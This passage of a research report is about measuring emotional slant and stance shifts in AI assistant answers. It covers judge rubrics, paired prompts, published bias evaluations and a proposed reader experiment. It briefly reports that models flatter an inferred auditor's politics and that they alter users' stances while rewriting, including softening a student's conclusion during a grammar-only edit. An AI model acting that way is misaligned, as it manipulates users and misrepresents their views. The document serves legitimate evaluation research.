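The totals over all five rows are 0 and −5, a gap of 5 points. Only the first three rows concern the turbines, and their totals are −1 and −3, so the gap in slant towards the turbines is 2 points. Readers could dispute the individual scores, since "cut down" might seem crueller than "kill", or just more old-fashioned.

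Some verbs also hint at whether a statement is credible. If an assistant writes that residents "claimed", rather than "reported", that the noise kept them awake, a reader may conclude that the residents are exaggerating. A low score for "claimed" would therefore reflect doubt about the residents' account as well as emotional colouring.

### A language model as judge

The most flexible method is to have a language model grade the text. Researchers write a *rubric*, a set of instructions that defines each score, and give it to the model along with the answer. For the wind farm, the rubric might assign 0 to an answer with no loaded description of the turbines, 1 to an answer with one or two, and 2 to an answer with more. It should exclude unpleasant facts that the answer states plainly, because otherwise an honest sentence about dead birds would count as slant.

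Judge models from different companies often agree. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), two other models agreed with the main judge on 92% and 94% of cases, while human graders agreed with each other on 85% in a similar test. These figures are less impressive than they look, because two judges that each called 90% of cases even-handed at random would still agree 82% of the time. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) replaced its judge with four other models and got a similar overall spread of scores for 10,000 episodes. That is reassuring, but models trained on much the same text may also miss the same things.

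### Paired prompts

A score for one answer is hard to interpret without knowing what tone the topic deserves. Researchers can avoid this problem by using *paired prompts* and comparing the same model's two answers. They might ask for a description of wind farms and then, in the same words, for one of gas plants. If the model writes that turbines "loom" and chimneys "stand" across many such pairs, it has a slant against wind power relative to gas.

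The method assumes that the two subjects deserve similar treatment. Gas plants and wind farms have different effects, so an accurate answer about one may have to be grimmer than one about the other. A model could also pass the test by being equally too enthusiastic about both, and then every answer would be slanted towards whatever the user asked about.

The prompt can also suggest who is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), models answered political survey questions after receiving cues about the asker, such as a job at a left-wing or right-wing think tank. As the cues moved from left to right, every model gave fewer answers closer to Democrats' views than to Republicans', with at most small exceptions. A difference between paired answers may therefore come from the model adapting to the user it infers, so researchers should phrase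 both requests neutrally or vary the apparent asker separately.

### Separating what a model says from how it says it

Most of this work concerns politics. In *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Bang, Chen and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to score content and style separately. They had eleven open models write 1,000 news headlines on each of 14 topics. For content, they recorded which aspects of a topic the headlines covered, such as economics or morality, and which people and institutions they named. For style, they used a target-directed classifier to score the headlines' sentiment towards the names that came up most.

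The models' content differed a lot. On same-sex marriage, one version of Llama 2 mentioned the Supreme Court almost twice as often as the average model. Three models that supported same-sex marriage scored as positive in style toward same-sex couples and negative toward bans. But a headline about couples who are "finally able to marry" after a long battle contains facts as well as feeling. Because the models chose their own facts, the style scores don't measure how they would have worded the same facts.

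OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes an evaluation with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, whose wording ranges from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. A judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 on five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant with charged language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
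- covering one side more than the other
- refusing to answer without a good reason

Charged language was one of the three most common problems, and it appeared mainly in answers to charged questions. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than its predecessors. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias.

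OpenAI recognises in its evaluation that style can amplify a slant even when every fact is correct, but it lets the model mirror the user's tone as long as its reasoning, coverage and facts stay neutral. A resident who asks furiously about turbines could get a somewhat furious answer that passes the evaluation, and its style might strengthen the resident's anger.

Anthropic's evaluation uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with each pair approaching one topic from opposing sides. A judge compares the depth, engagement and evidence of the two answers. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The test is a compromise between comparing only length and requiring identical wording. Anthropic notes that the first would miss subtle bias in word choice and the second would fail nearly every model.

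*Clash of Languages* (2026) applies the same rubric to answers in several languages. It also subtracts the pro side's refusal and hedging scores from the con side's, so the sign of the gap shows which side the model refused or hedged more. If a judge rated hedging at 4 in the answer against wind farms and 1 in the answer for them, the gap would be +3, meaning the model hedged more when arguing against wind farms.

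### High scores for fairness, low scores for tone

The 2026 evaluation that pays most attention to tone gives a much worse picture. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, paired 50 left-coded subjects with right-coded counterparts, such as gun control with Second Amendment rights. They asked each model to describe how good, bad, right or wrong each one is, using five phrasings, which produced 1,000 pairs of answers. A judge then rated each pair as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias, with the help of a list of 38 techniques. They call the resulting percentage *Sentiment Consistency*, and they also ran Anthropic's test on several of the same models:

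| Model | Even-handedness (Anthropic's test) | Sentiment Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% |

A model can evidently help both sides equally and still treat them differently. Phan and colleagues give the example of a speech that was well received but included controversial claims. Whichever of those two points comes last leaves the stronger impression, although the facts are the same in either order.

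The low percentages reflect more than style, though. The 38 techniques include loaded words and verbs that cast doubt, such as "alleged", but also leaving out facts and quoting only friendly experts. The two answers in a pair also describe different subjects, so their facts can't match. Most of the prompts are requests for one-sided text, so the results are a poor guide to how a model answers an ordinary question.

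The phrasing of the request greatly affected the scores. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 18% when asked to "tell me how" good or bad something is and 71% when asked to argue for it. The choice of judge mattered less but affected some rankings. Three of four judges rated GPT-5.5 more consistent than Grok 4.3, while the fourth rated it less consistent.

A model can also raise its tone score just by hedging everything, because that makes it sound balanced. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness, its Sentiment Consistency rose from 39% to 51%, but its helpfulness score fell from 64% to 52%. Training a small model on both goals at once improved both scores and raised the tone score from 21% to 62%.

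### When models summarise or rewrite

Rewriting tasks make comparison more direct, because researchers can check a model's text against the original. They can also ask whether the model changed the text's style or its *stance*, meaning its position for or against something.

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models, now old, summarise 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. The best known of the four was GPT-3.5. Another model labelled each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the label changed in 21.86% of cases. For reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. Complete reversals between positive and negative were rare, at about 2% or less in each direction.

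These labels describe whole texts, so they don't show which target the change affected. Summaries also have to leave things out, and if a reviewer loved a camera but the summary lists only its features, the change comes from the selection of content as much as from the wording. Some of the changes may be labelling errors, since a classifier can label two versions of a borderline text differently.

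There is better evidence that models change the style of posts they rephrase. Yifei Wang and colleagues had models rephrase 50,000 tweets about climate change, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Writing Tools Quietly Neutralize Human Emotions*. Both positive and negative tweets became more neutral, even when the models were told to preserve their sentiment. DIGIT quotes one of the researchers as saying that negative tweets moved further than positive ones, so the overall shift was towards the positive.

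*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found almost the opposite. Three models revised 86 student essays about self-driving cars and roughly doubled the use of both positive and negative emotional language. The results may differ because models pull all text towards a similar, moderately emotional register, which would make an angry tweet calmer and a flat essay more emotional. This is only a guess, since the studies also used different models, instructions and measures.

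The essays' stance changed too. One student had concluded that America was "not ready for self-driving cars". A model that was supposed to correct only the grammar added that this was true until the country could introduce them efficiently, which made the student's objection conditional.

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), researchers at Oxford and the Hasso Plattner Institute, looked for changes in stance. They asked nine models to improve or draft social media posts while preserving the writer's meaning. Five classifiers compared each post with typical human posts for and against the topic, and gave it a combined score from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The bias is the new score minus the old one, so a post that goes from 0.60 to 0.70 has a bias of +0.10. One of Google's Gemma models moved posts towards support on every topic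 except atheism, and the other models showed broadly similar patterns.

A classifier might score an enthusiastic tone as support, so style could explain some of this. Clearer writing alone is a less likely explanation, since it should raise the scores of supportive posts and lower those of critical ones. Tsirtsis and colleagues then showed, using a mathematical model and simulations rather than readers, that such biases could spread and grow through a social network.

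Human readers noticed both kinds of change in the study by Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. Across several experiments, 2,939 people wrote paragraphs about political issues and also got a version from an AI model, which they could edit. Readers who didn't know which was which then rated the writers. In the main experiment, these were some of the differences between the AI-assisted paragraphs and the same people's own writing, on scales from 0 to 100:

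| How the writer seemed | Difference with AI (points) |
|---|---|
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Hopeful | +9.1 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Extreme in their opinion | +4.5 |
| Disgusted | −3.5 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

More hope and less anger are mainly changes of tone, while a more extreme opinion is a change of stance. The model often received only a rating or some bullet points, so it had to invent part of the content. When it had the writer's whole paragraph to rewrite, the average distortion was about half as large (4.8 points, compared with 10.5 for a rating alone). Writers accepted most of the distortion, editing the AI's version only 23% of the time and preferring it to their own in 63% of cases.

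| Study | What changed | Style or stance? |
|---|---|---|
| Alessa and colleagues | Sentiment of the whole text | Unclear, since summaries also drop content |
| Wang and colleagues | Strength of emotion | Mostly style |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | Emotional words and conclusions | Both |
| Tsirtsis and colleagues | Support for the topic | Mostly stance |
| Röttger and colleagues | The writer's apparent emotions and opinion | Both |

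### Checking the scores against readers

A text score measures influence only if it predicts change in readers. It may not, since Google DeepMind's model didn't influence policy views significantly more when it used more manipulative cues. The most direct check would be to score many pairs of answers with the same facts, show them to randomly assigned readers, and see whether pairs with a larger gap in score also produce a larger gap in readers' feelings about the topic.

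Asking people whether a text seems slanted doesn't measure how much it influences them. Harrison (2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in language models' answers on contentious topics. But readers who notice a slant may discount it, so the most obviously slanted answers may not be the most influential.

Persuasion is closer to what matters. In a further experiment, Röttger and colleagues found that AI-assisted writing persuaded readers more when the AI had distorted it more. But the distortions included clearer writing and more information, so the result doesn't validate a tone score. *When AI Rewrites the News* (2026) is better suited because it varies the tone of news stories (neutral or extreme) separately from their balance and measures readers' emotions. With about 180 people across its four main groups, it would have an 80% chance of detecting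 an effect of tone only if the effect were at least about 0.4 standard deviations.

*Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (De Lima, Liu and Yang, 2026) includes a partial test of how wording affects readers, using a collection of factual claims called FrameRef. One model rewrote each claim in five ways, including an emotional and a sensationalist version, and a second model checked that the main assertion hadn't changed. People then made 2,400 judgements about whether claims were true, without looking anything up. The wording affected how often they accepted false claims (p = .038), but had no reliable effect for true ones (p = .23).

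This shows that an automatic label such as "emotional" can correspond to some difference in how people respond, but not that emotional wording makes false claims more believable. On topics they knew well, people accepted emotional versions more often than chance would predict, but they also did so with the original wording. The rewrites also didn't always preserve the facts. In one sample, the plain claim that Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas, became a sentence about the "legendary blues guitarist" that no longer mentioned Dallas. Because people judged truth and didn't report their feelings, a text score that predicted their answers would measure influence on beliefs.

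## An evaluation that separates feelings from beliefs

No published experiment appears to have varied an assistant's style, kept its facts the same, and measured both people's feelings and their beliefs about the topic. The following design would do that. It is a proposal that combines methods from published research, and nobody has yet run it as a whole. Researchers would:

1. Collect a model's ordinary answers to questions such as whether a town should allow a wind farm. These are the *natural* answers.
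2. Rewrite each answer in a plain style and in two deliberately slanted styles, one favourable to the topic and one unfavourable.
3. Check that all the versions make the same claims.
4. Let chance decide which version each person reads.
5. Measure feelings and beliefs immediately and again four weeks later.
6. Test whether feelings differ between the groups, and whether beliefs are close enough to count as the same.

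The main comparison is between the natural and plain answers. The slanted versions test whether the experiment can detect an effect of style at all. If readers feel the same about a topic after slanted answers as after plain ones, the measures may be too crude, and a null result for the natural answers would be weak evidence that their style has no effect.

### Rewriting an answer twice

A language model can write the plain versions cheaply, but it tends to change more than the style. In *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o rewrote negative film reviews as positive ones. One reviewer had expected the cast's acting instructors to interrupt the film and apologise. In the rewrite, the reviewer was amazed at the unique performances the instructors had crafted. GPT-4o also corrected typos nearly every time, whether it was making the sentiment positive or negative.

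Their remedy is to rewrite twice. For the wind farm, a model would turn the natural answer into a plain one and then turn the plain one back into the original style. Researchers would compare these two rewrites:

style effect = average feeling after the restored answer − average feeling after the plain answer

Both texts are rewrites, so side effects of rewriting, such as corrected typos, should cancel out. This works if the side effects are the same in both directions and their effect on the outcome doesn't depend on the style. Reber and colleagues tested the method on reward models, which score answers during a model's training, so it may work less well with human readers.

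The restored answer is also no longer what the assistant wrote, so it should go to an extra group of readers instead of replacing the natural answer. If people respond to both answers the same way, the rewriter's side effects are probably small.

### Checking that the claims match

One model would list the claims in each version. A second model and two people, none of whom know which version is the natural one, would then look for each claim in the other version. They should compare content, certainty and emphasis, as in these invented examples:

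| Compared | Natural answer | Plain answer | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | "Cats kill far more birds" | "Cats also kill birds" | The plain answer loses the comparison |
| Certainty | "The hum stays under 40 decibels" | "The sound is typically under 40 decibels" | Only the plain answer allows for exceptions |
| Emphasis | Rent comes first and gets two sentences | Rent comes last and gets half a sentence | Readers may conclude that rent matters less |

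When two versions don't match, researchers should edit the plain one, because they want to evaluate the natural one. If the natural answer is too confident about the noise, the plain answer has to be equally confident. The human checkers are necessary because models can miss obvious changes, as one did in the FrameRef collection.

Even perfectly matched texts can lead readers to different beliefs. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, give the example of a study that describes an unnamed country as either "a democracy" or "not a democracy". People who read "a democracy" are more likely to imagine a country in Europe, so the two groups' beliefs differ in more ways than the researchers intended. Dafoe et al. reviewed comparable experiments and found signs that the researchers were aware of this problem in only 14% of them.

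They recommend *placebo tests*, which are questions whose answers shouldn't depend on the change in wording. For the wind farm, researchers could ask how far the turbines would be from the nearest house, or whether the company has a poor safety record. If readers of the natural and plain answers reply differently, they have inferred facts from the wording.

Dafoe and colleagues also tested three ways to prevent such inferences. Asking people to think about the scenario in the abstract didn't help. Stating the background details helped, but only for those details and others closely related to them. Describing a situation in which chance had determined the feature of interest worked best, and tended to reduce differences in all background beliefs. Telling readers that a coin toss decided the wording of their answer applies the same idea to style.

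### What to ask readers

Readers would complete the short questionnaire on feelings, mood, factual beliefs and liking for the assistant. They would also rate how much each of the five considerations (noise, height, rent, birds and backup power) matters to their view. These ratings measure belief importance, and a change in them would not be evidence against affective influence.

It is also useful to ask participants what the answer said, because people often misread AI answers. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) found that 19.3% of participants' responses moved away from the AI's position. The share fell to 12.2% when the researchers measured movement against the position participants thought the AI had taken.

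### One test for feelings and another for beliefs

For feelings, an ordinary significance test is enough. It shows whether readers of the natural and plain answers differ by more than chance would easily produce.

Beliefs need a different test, because a non-significant difference may only mean that the study was too small. In the procedure from *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), researchers first choose a margin, such as 2.5 points on a 100-point scale. They then run two one-sided tests, one to reject a difference of −2.5 or lower and the other to reject one of +2.5 or higher. If both tests reject these differences, the beliefs count as equivalent. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −2.5 and +2.5.

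Suppose 1,713 people read each version and their answers about noise have a standard deviation of 25 points. The 90% interval then extends about 1.4 points on either side of the observed difference, and the 95% interval about 1.7 points.

| Observed difference in belief | 90% interval | Different from zero? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | −0.9 to 1.9 | No | Yes |
| 1.5 points | 0.1 to 2.9 | No | No |
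| 3.0 points | 1.6 to 4.4 | Yes | No |

Researchers often misinterpret the middle row. Its difference of 1.5 points isn't statistically significant, but the study can't rule out a difference larger than the margin. In a very large study, a difference in belief could also be statistically significant and still count as equivalent, because it is real but smaller than the margin.

A difference in feelings would be good evidence of affective influence if every belief passed its equivalence test. If the test for one belief was inconclusive, the study should recruit more people.

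### How many readers the tests need

An effect of 0.10 standard deviations is 2.5 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size in feelings, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² ÷ 0.10² ≈ 1,570 people.

To have an 80% chance of showing that a belief is equivalent within 0.10 standard deviations, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² ÷ 0.10² ≈ 1,713 people.

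In each formula, the first number in brackets limits false positives and the second sets the chance of success. The second formula assumes that the true difference in belief is zero. If the difference is 0.03 standard deviations, still well within the margin, the chance of showing equivalence with 1,713 people per group falls to about 64%.

Measuring people beforehand reduces these numbers considerably. Borm, Fransen and Lemmens (2007), in *A simple sample size formula for analysis of covariance*, show that adjusting for an earlier score multiplies the required sample by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the earlier and later scores. At r = 0.7, the multiplier is 0.51:

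| Aim (80% chance of success) | People per group without a pre-test | With a pre-test (r = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a difference of 0.10 in feelings | 1,570 | 800 |
| Show equivalence within 0.10 for one belief | 1,713 | 870 |
| Show equivalence within 0.10 for all five beliefs | 2,680 | 1,370 |

The last row is there because every belief has to pass. If each of five independent tests has an 80% chance of passing, the chance that all five pass is only 33%. Answers to a single factual question may also be less stable than ratings of feelings. If answers before and after had a correlation of 0.5, a pre-test would reduce the number needed for one belief only to about 1,285.

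The evidence is mixed on whether pre-tests distort results. *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias* reports six studies in which designs with repeated measurements were much more precise and introduced little or no bias. But Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, cite much larger experiments by Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler in which such designs produced smaller effects than designs that asked people only once. Researchers could skip the pre-test for a random part of the sample to see whether style affects those people differently.

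A pre-test can also lead some participants to drop out, as *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* points out. If researchers ask the questions a week early and a third of people don't come back, they have to start with 1,200 people per group to end up with 800. That is still fewer than 1,570, although each person who returns takes part twice.

### Why mediation analysis isn't enough

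*Mediation analysis* seems to offer an easier way to separate feelings from beliefs. Researchers estimate how much style changes a belief and how strongly that belief is related to feelings. They multiply the two to get the indirect effect and call the rest of the effect on feelings direct:

direct effect = total effect − (effect of style on belief × effect of belief on feelings)

The study randomly assigned the style people read, but not their beliefs. Someone who loves machinery may both expect turbines to be quiet and enjoy looking at them. This makes beliefs about noise seem to affect feelings more than they do.

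Suppose an unfavourable style makes people expect more noise by 4 points and lowers their feelings by 2 points. If each point of expected noise really lowers feelings by 0.2 points, the belief accounts for 0.8 points of the drop and the direct effect for the other 1.2. But if love of machinery inflates the estimate from 0.2 to 0.5, the belief seems to account for all 2 points, and the analysis misses the direct effect.

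The error can also go the other way. If each point of expected noise really lowers feelings by 0.5 points, the belief explains the whole effect. But a vague question about noise could reduce the estimate to 0.25. The analysis would then show a direct effect of 1 point when there is none.

The equivalence test doesn't require estimating how beliefs affect feelings, but it can miss effects that work through beliefs. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (Blackwell, Ma and Opacic, 2024) shows that this can happen even when the average belief doesn't change. For example, the word "drone" might lead half of readers to expect 10 points more noise and the other half to expect 10 points less. Suppose the first half hate noise, so their feelings fall by 5 points, while the second half don't care about it. Average belief stays the same and average feeling falls by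 2.5 points, so the result would look exactly like affective influence even though beliefs caused the entire change.

An unchanged average rules out changes in belief only if the wording never moves different people's beliefs in opposite directions. Blackwell and colleagues consider this a strong assumption that nobody can prove, although researchers can look for evidence against it. In the example, if the changes were unrelated to what people believed before, the standard deviation of the noise answers would rise from 25 to about 27. Researchers would probably notice this increase with 1,700 people per group.

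A better solution is to control beliefs as well as style. Before reading the answer, a random half of each group could study a table of the five facts and retake a quiz until they got every question right. The style could then hardly change their beliefs about noise, rent, height, birds or backup power. If the style still affected their feelings as much as everyone else's, those five beliefs would probably not explain the effect. These readers could still suspect a hidden problem, so they should get the coin-toss notice too.

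### How many facts a style is worth

A 2-point change in feelings is hard to judge on its own. Researchers could make it easier to interpret by varying style and facts independently and comparing their effects. Some readers would get the five original facts, others would get one more favourable fact, and others two more. Within each of these groups, chance would decide who read the natural style and who read the plain one. Then:

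value of the style in facts = effect of the style ÷ effect of one extra fact

If the natural style raised feelings by 1.2 points and each extra fact raised them by 0.8, the style would have the same effect as 1.5 extra facts. But with standard errors of 0.5 for the style and 0.2 for a fact, that ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 3. Facts also differ in strength, so researchers should rotate several through the experiment. If an extra fact hardly changes feelings, the ratio is meaningless, and they should report the two effects separately.

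The experiment by Wu and colleagues is the closest precedent. They showed 304 Americans AI answers that contained either one fact and one source or at least two of each. The answers were hesitant, neutral or highly confident in tone. Before and after reading, participants rated how likely a factual claim was to be true or how much they agreed with an opinion. Detailed answers in a neutral tone were associated with the largest overall changes in belief.

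The experiment shows that varying both at once is practical, but its tones don't meet the definition of style, because "I'm not sure" gives the reader information about how certain a claim is. The researchers also didn't ask how people felt about the topics.

Adding facts would also help researchers set a limit on the combined effect of the five beliefs. Randomly assigning who reads an extra fact about noise would give researchers some evidence of how much such facts affect feelings.

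### Many topics

An experiment on wind farms alone can't show how a model's style affects feelings about topics in general. Suppose the effect varies between topics with a standard deviation of 0.10. Studying one randomly chosen topic would then leave an uncertainty of about 0.10 in the estimate of the typical effect, however many people took part. With 40 topics, that part of the uncertainty falls to 0.10 ÷ √40, or about 0.016.

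Researchers should draw topics at random from a list of subjects that people ask assistants about, because hand-picked topics are likely to be the most emotional. The analysis should treat the chosen topics as a sample from that list. Clifford and Rainey describe statistical methods for this in *Estimators for Topic-Sampling Designs*. Each topic also needs several natural answers, because a model may write "loom" in one answer and "rise" in the next.

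Showing each person several styles could save money, because it can give a more precise estimate from the same number of people. Liu and Zhang describe an experiment in which 453 people rated government spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor", in random order. Based on each person's first rating alone, support on a three-point scale was 0.289 points lower for "welfare", with a standard error of 0.070. Based on both ratings, it was 0.278 points lower, with a standard error of 0.033.

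The first version a person sees may affect their response to the second, which is called *carryover*. For example, a plain answer may seem cheerful after a gloomy one. If carryover is 2 points larger in one order than in the other, the combined estimate is wrong by 1 point. The usual statistical check for this is unreliable. It missed a gap of 0.20 points that Liu and Zhang created by altering the welfare data. The safest course is to show each person a different topic each time and to analyse the first topic separately, because no earlier answer can have affected it.

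### Weeks of answers

People may read hundreds of answers from the same assistant, so measuring the effect of one answer could understate the assistant's influence. But researchers can't simply multiply that effect by the number of answers, because effects can fade with repetition, as some did in the four-week experiment by Kirk and colleagues.

A longer study could have people ask an assistant about local issues twice a week for a month, with wind power coming up eight times. One group would always get answers slanted against turbines, and another would get plain answers. A third would get equally loaded answers, half favouring turbines and half opposing them. If only the first group's feelings changed, that would suggest an assistant's slant matters mainly when it is consistent.

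### When style changes the next question

In a conversation, style can affect which facts a person gets by changing what they ask next. Thibodeau and Boroditsky found that people wanted to investigate different things depending on whether crime was called a beast or a virus. A resident who reads that turbines "loom" may ask about accidents, while one who reads that they "rise" may ask about rent. Their beliefs would then differ because the assistant had told them different things.

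Researchers could use two kinds of conversation to deal with this. In the scripted kind, all participants would see the same follow-up questions and facts, in either the natural or the plain style. In the free kind, participants would ask their own questions, and for some participants a second model would rewrite each answer in the plain style before they saw it. The conversations should be long enough for differences to develop. Akbulut and colleagues required at least five exchanges in their manipulation studies, and the petition conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments averaged 4.9.

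The scripted conversations would measure the effect of style with the facts held constant, and the free ones would measure its total effect in conditions closer to ordinary use. A larger effect in the free conversations would suggest that style works partly by changing what people ask, though it could also be larger because people pay more attention to answers they asked for.

### Simulated readers

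Recruiting thousands of human readers is expensive, so researchers increasingly have language models answer questionnaires as if they were people. These simulations seem better at predicting the direction of an effect than its size. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, compared simulated and human participants in three foreign policy experiments. The simulated effects went in the same direction as the human ones, but how closely the simulations matched people varied between tasks. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that some models reproduced the direction of the effects in a human experiment, while others exaggerated or distorted the size of the effects.

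This makes simulated readers unsuitable for the equivalence test, which depends entirely on effect size. They may also know too much. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) mentions earlier research that found a "hyper-accuracy distortion", in which simulated people answer more accurately than real ones. A simulated resident who already knows how loud turbines are would give the same answer after reading a response in any style, so style would seem not to affect beliefs.

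Simulations are more useful before the experiment. *UnexpectedParrots* describes improving a questionnaire by reading the models' reasoning to check whether they interpret each question as intended. For the wind farm, this might show that some readers take "How do you feel about the turbines?" as a question about energy policy. Simulated readers could also help researchers choose which of several hundred pairs of answers to test on people.

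Hullman and Broska (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, discuss a way to use simulations in the final estimate as well. *Statistical calibration* uses human data to correct the simulation's errors. In its simplest form:

corrected effect = simulated effect on all pairs + (human effect − simulated effect) on the pairs that people read

Suppose simulated readers show an average effect of 4 points across 200 pairs of answers. Human readers see a random 40 of these pairs and show an effect of 1.5 points, while the simulation gives 4.5 for the same 40. The corrected effect is 4 + (1.5 − 4.5) = 1 point. This method can give a more precise estimate for the same money if its assumptions hold. But it still needs human readers, and it saves little if the simulation's errors vary a lot from pair to pair.

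### Consent and debriefing

Researchers can probably be open about the study's purpose without ruining it. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson repeated five experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them what the researchers intended. Telling them didn't change the effects. A consent form could therefore explain that the study is about how the wording of AI answers affects readers, and that some answers may be slanted, without saying which version a person will get. Since style effects may be very small, it would still be worth testing a vaguer form on part of the sample.

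The slanted versions could leave people with feelings they wouldn't otherwise have had. Researchers should avoid showing these versions to anyone who is about to make a related decision, such as residents of a town with a vote on turbines next month. Afterwards, they should show every participant the plain version, point out the loaded words and correct any overconfident claims. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed participants with a video, written text and a compulsory quiz, which is a good model because people often skip a page of text. In a study lasting several weeks, the debriefing should come after the final measurement, and the consent form should mention the delay.

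### No style is a neutral zero

If readers of the natural answer like turbines 2 points more than readers of the plain answer, the natural style may be too warm or the plain style too cold. The experiment can't show which, because plain writing also affects readers, who may see it as honest and expert or as indifferent. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the combination that changed beliefs most included a neutral tone, so neutral wording can still influence readers.

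Researchers can rely less on a single baseline by having several people and models write plain versions. They can also add a group that reads no answer, although that group would differ in the information it received as well as the style. If the natural answer raises feelings by about 2 points compared with every plain version, the result is fairly robust. If the difference ranges from −1 to 4 across plain versions, it depends more on the choice of baseline than on the assistant.

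### When a developer should act

A large enough study can find a statistically significant effect that is too small to justify changing a model. Developers should therefore decide in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, then test whether the real effect exceeds it. *Simulation-Based Power Analyses for the Smallest Effect Size of Interest* calls this *minimum-effect testing*. If a developer chose 1 point out of 100, the lower end of the 90% interval would have to be above 1. With 1,713 people per group and no pre-test, an observed effect of 2.5 points would just pass, because its interval starts at 1.1, but an observed effect of 2 points would fail.

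One point is an arbitrary threshold, but a low threshold is reasonable for an assistant with a billion users, especially on subjects that people vote on. The effect should also be in the same direction across many answers about a topic. If a model's natural style consistently made people feel more than one point worse about wind farms than several plain versions did, while their factual beliefs stayed equivalent, the developer would have good reason to act.

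If beliefs changed too, the result wouldn't be clear evidence of affective influence. But the developer might have a more serious problem, because wording that leads people to expect more noise than the facts support is misleading, whatever it does to their feelings.

Some effects on feelings should stay, such as the fear caused by an urgent warning about carbon monoxide. The developer therefore has to judge whether a feeling fits the facts, which a significance test can't show. The case for removing a consistent slant is stronger for contested topics such as wind farms, where people who agree on the facts still feel differently.

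After changing the model, the developer should repeat the experiment with new readers instead of relying on a count of loaded words, because the count may not predict the effect on readers.
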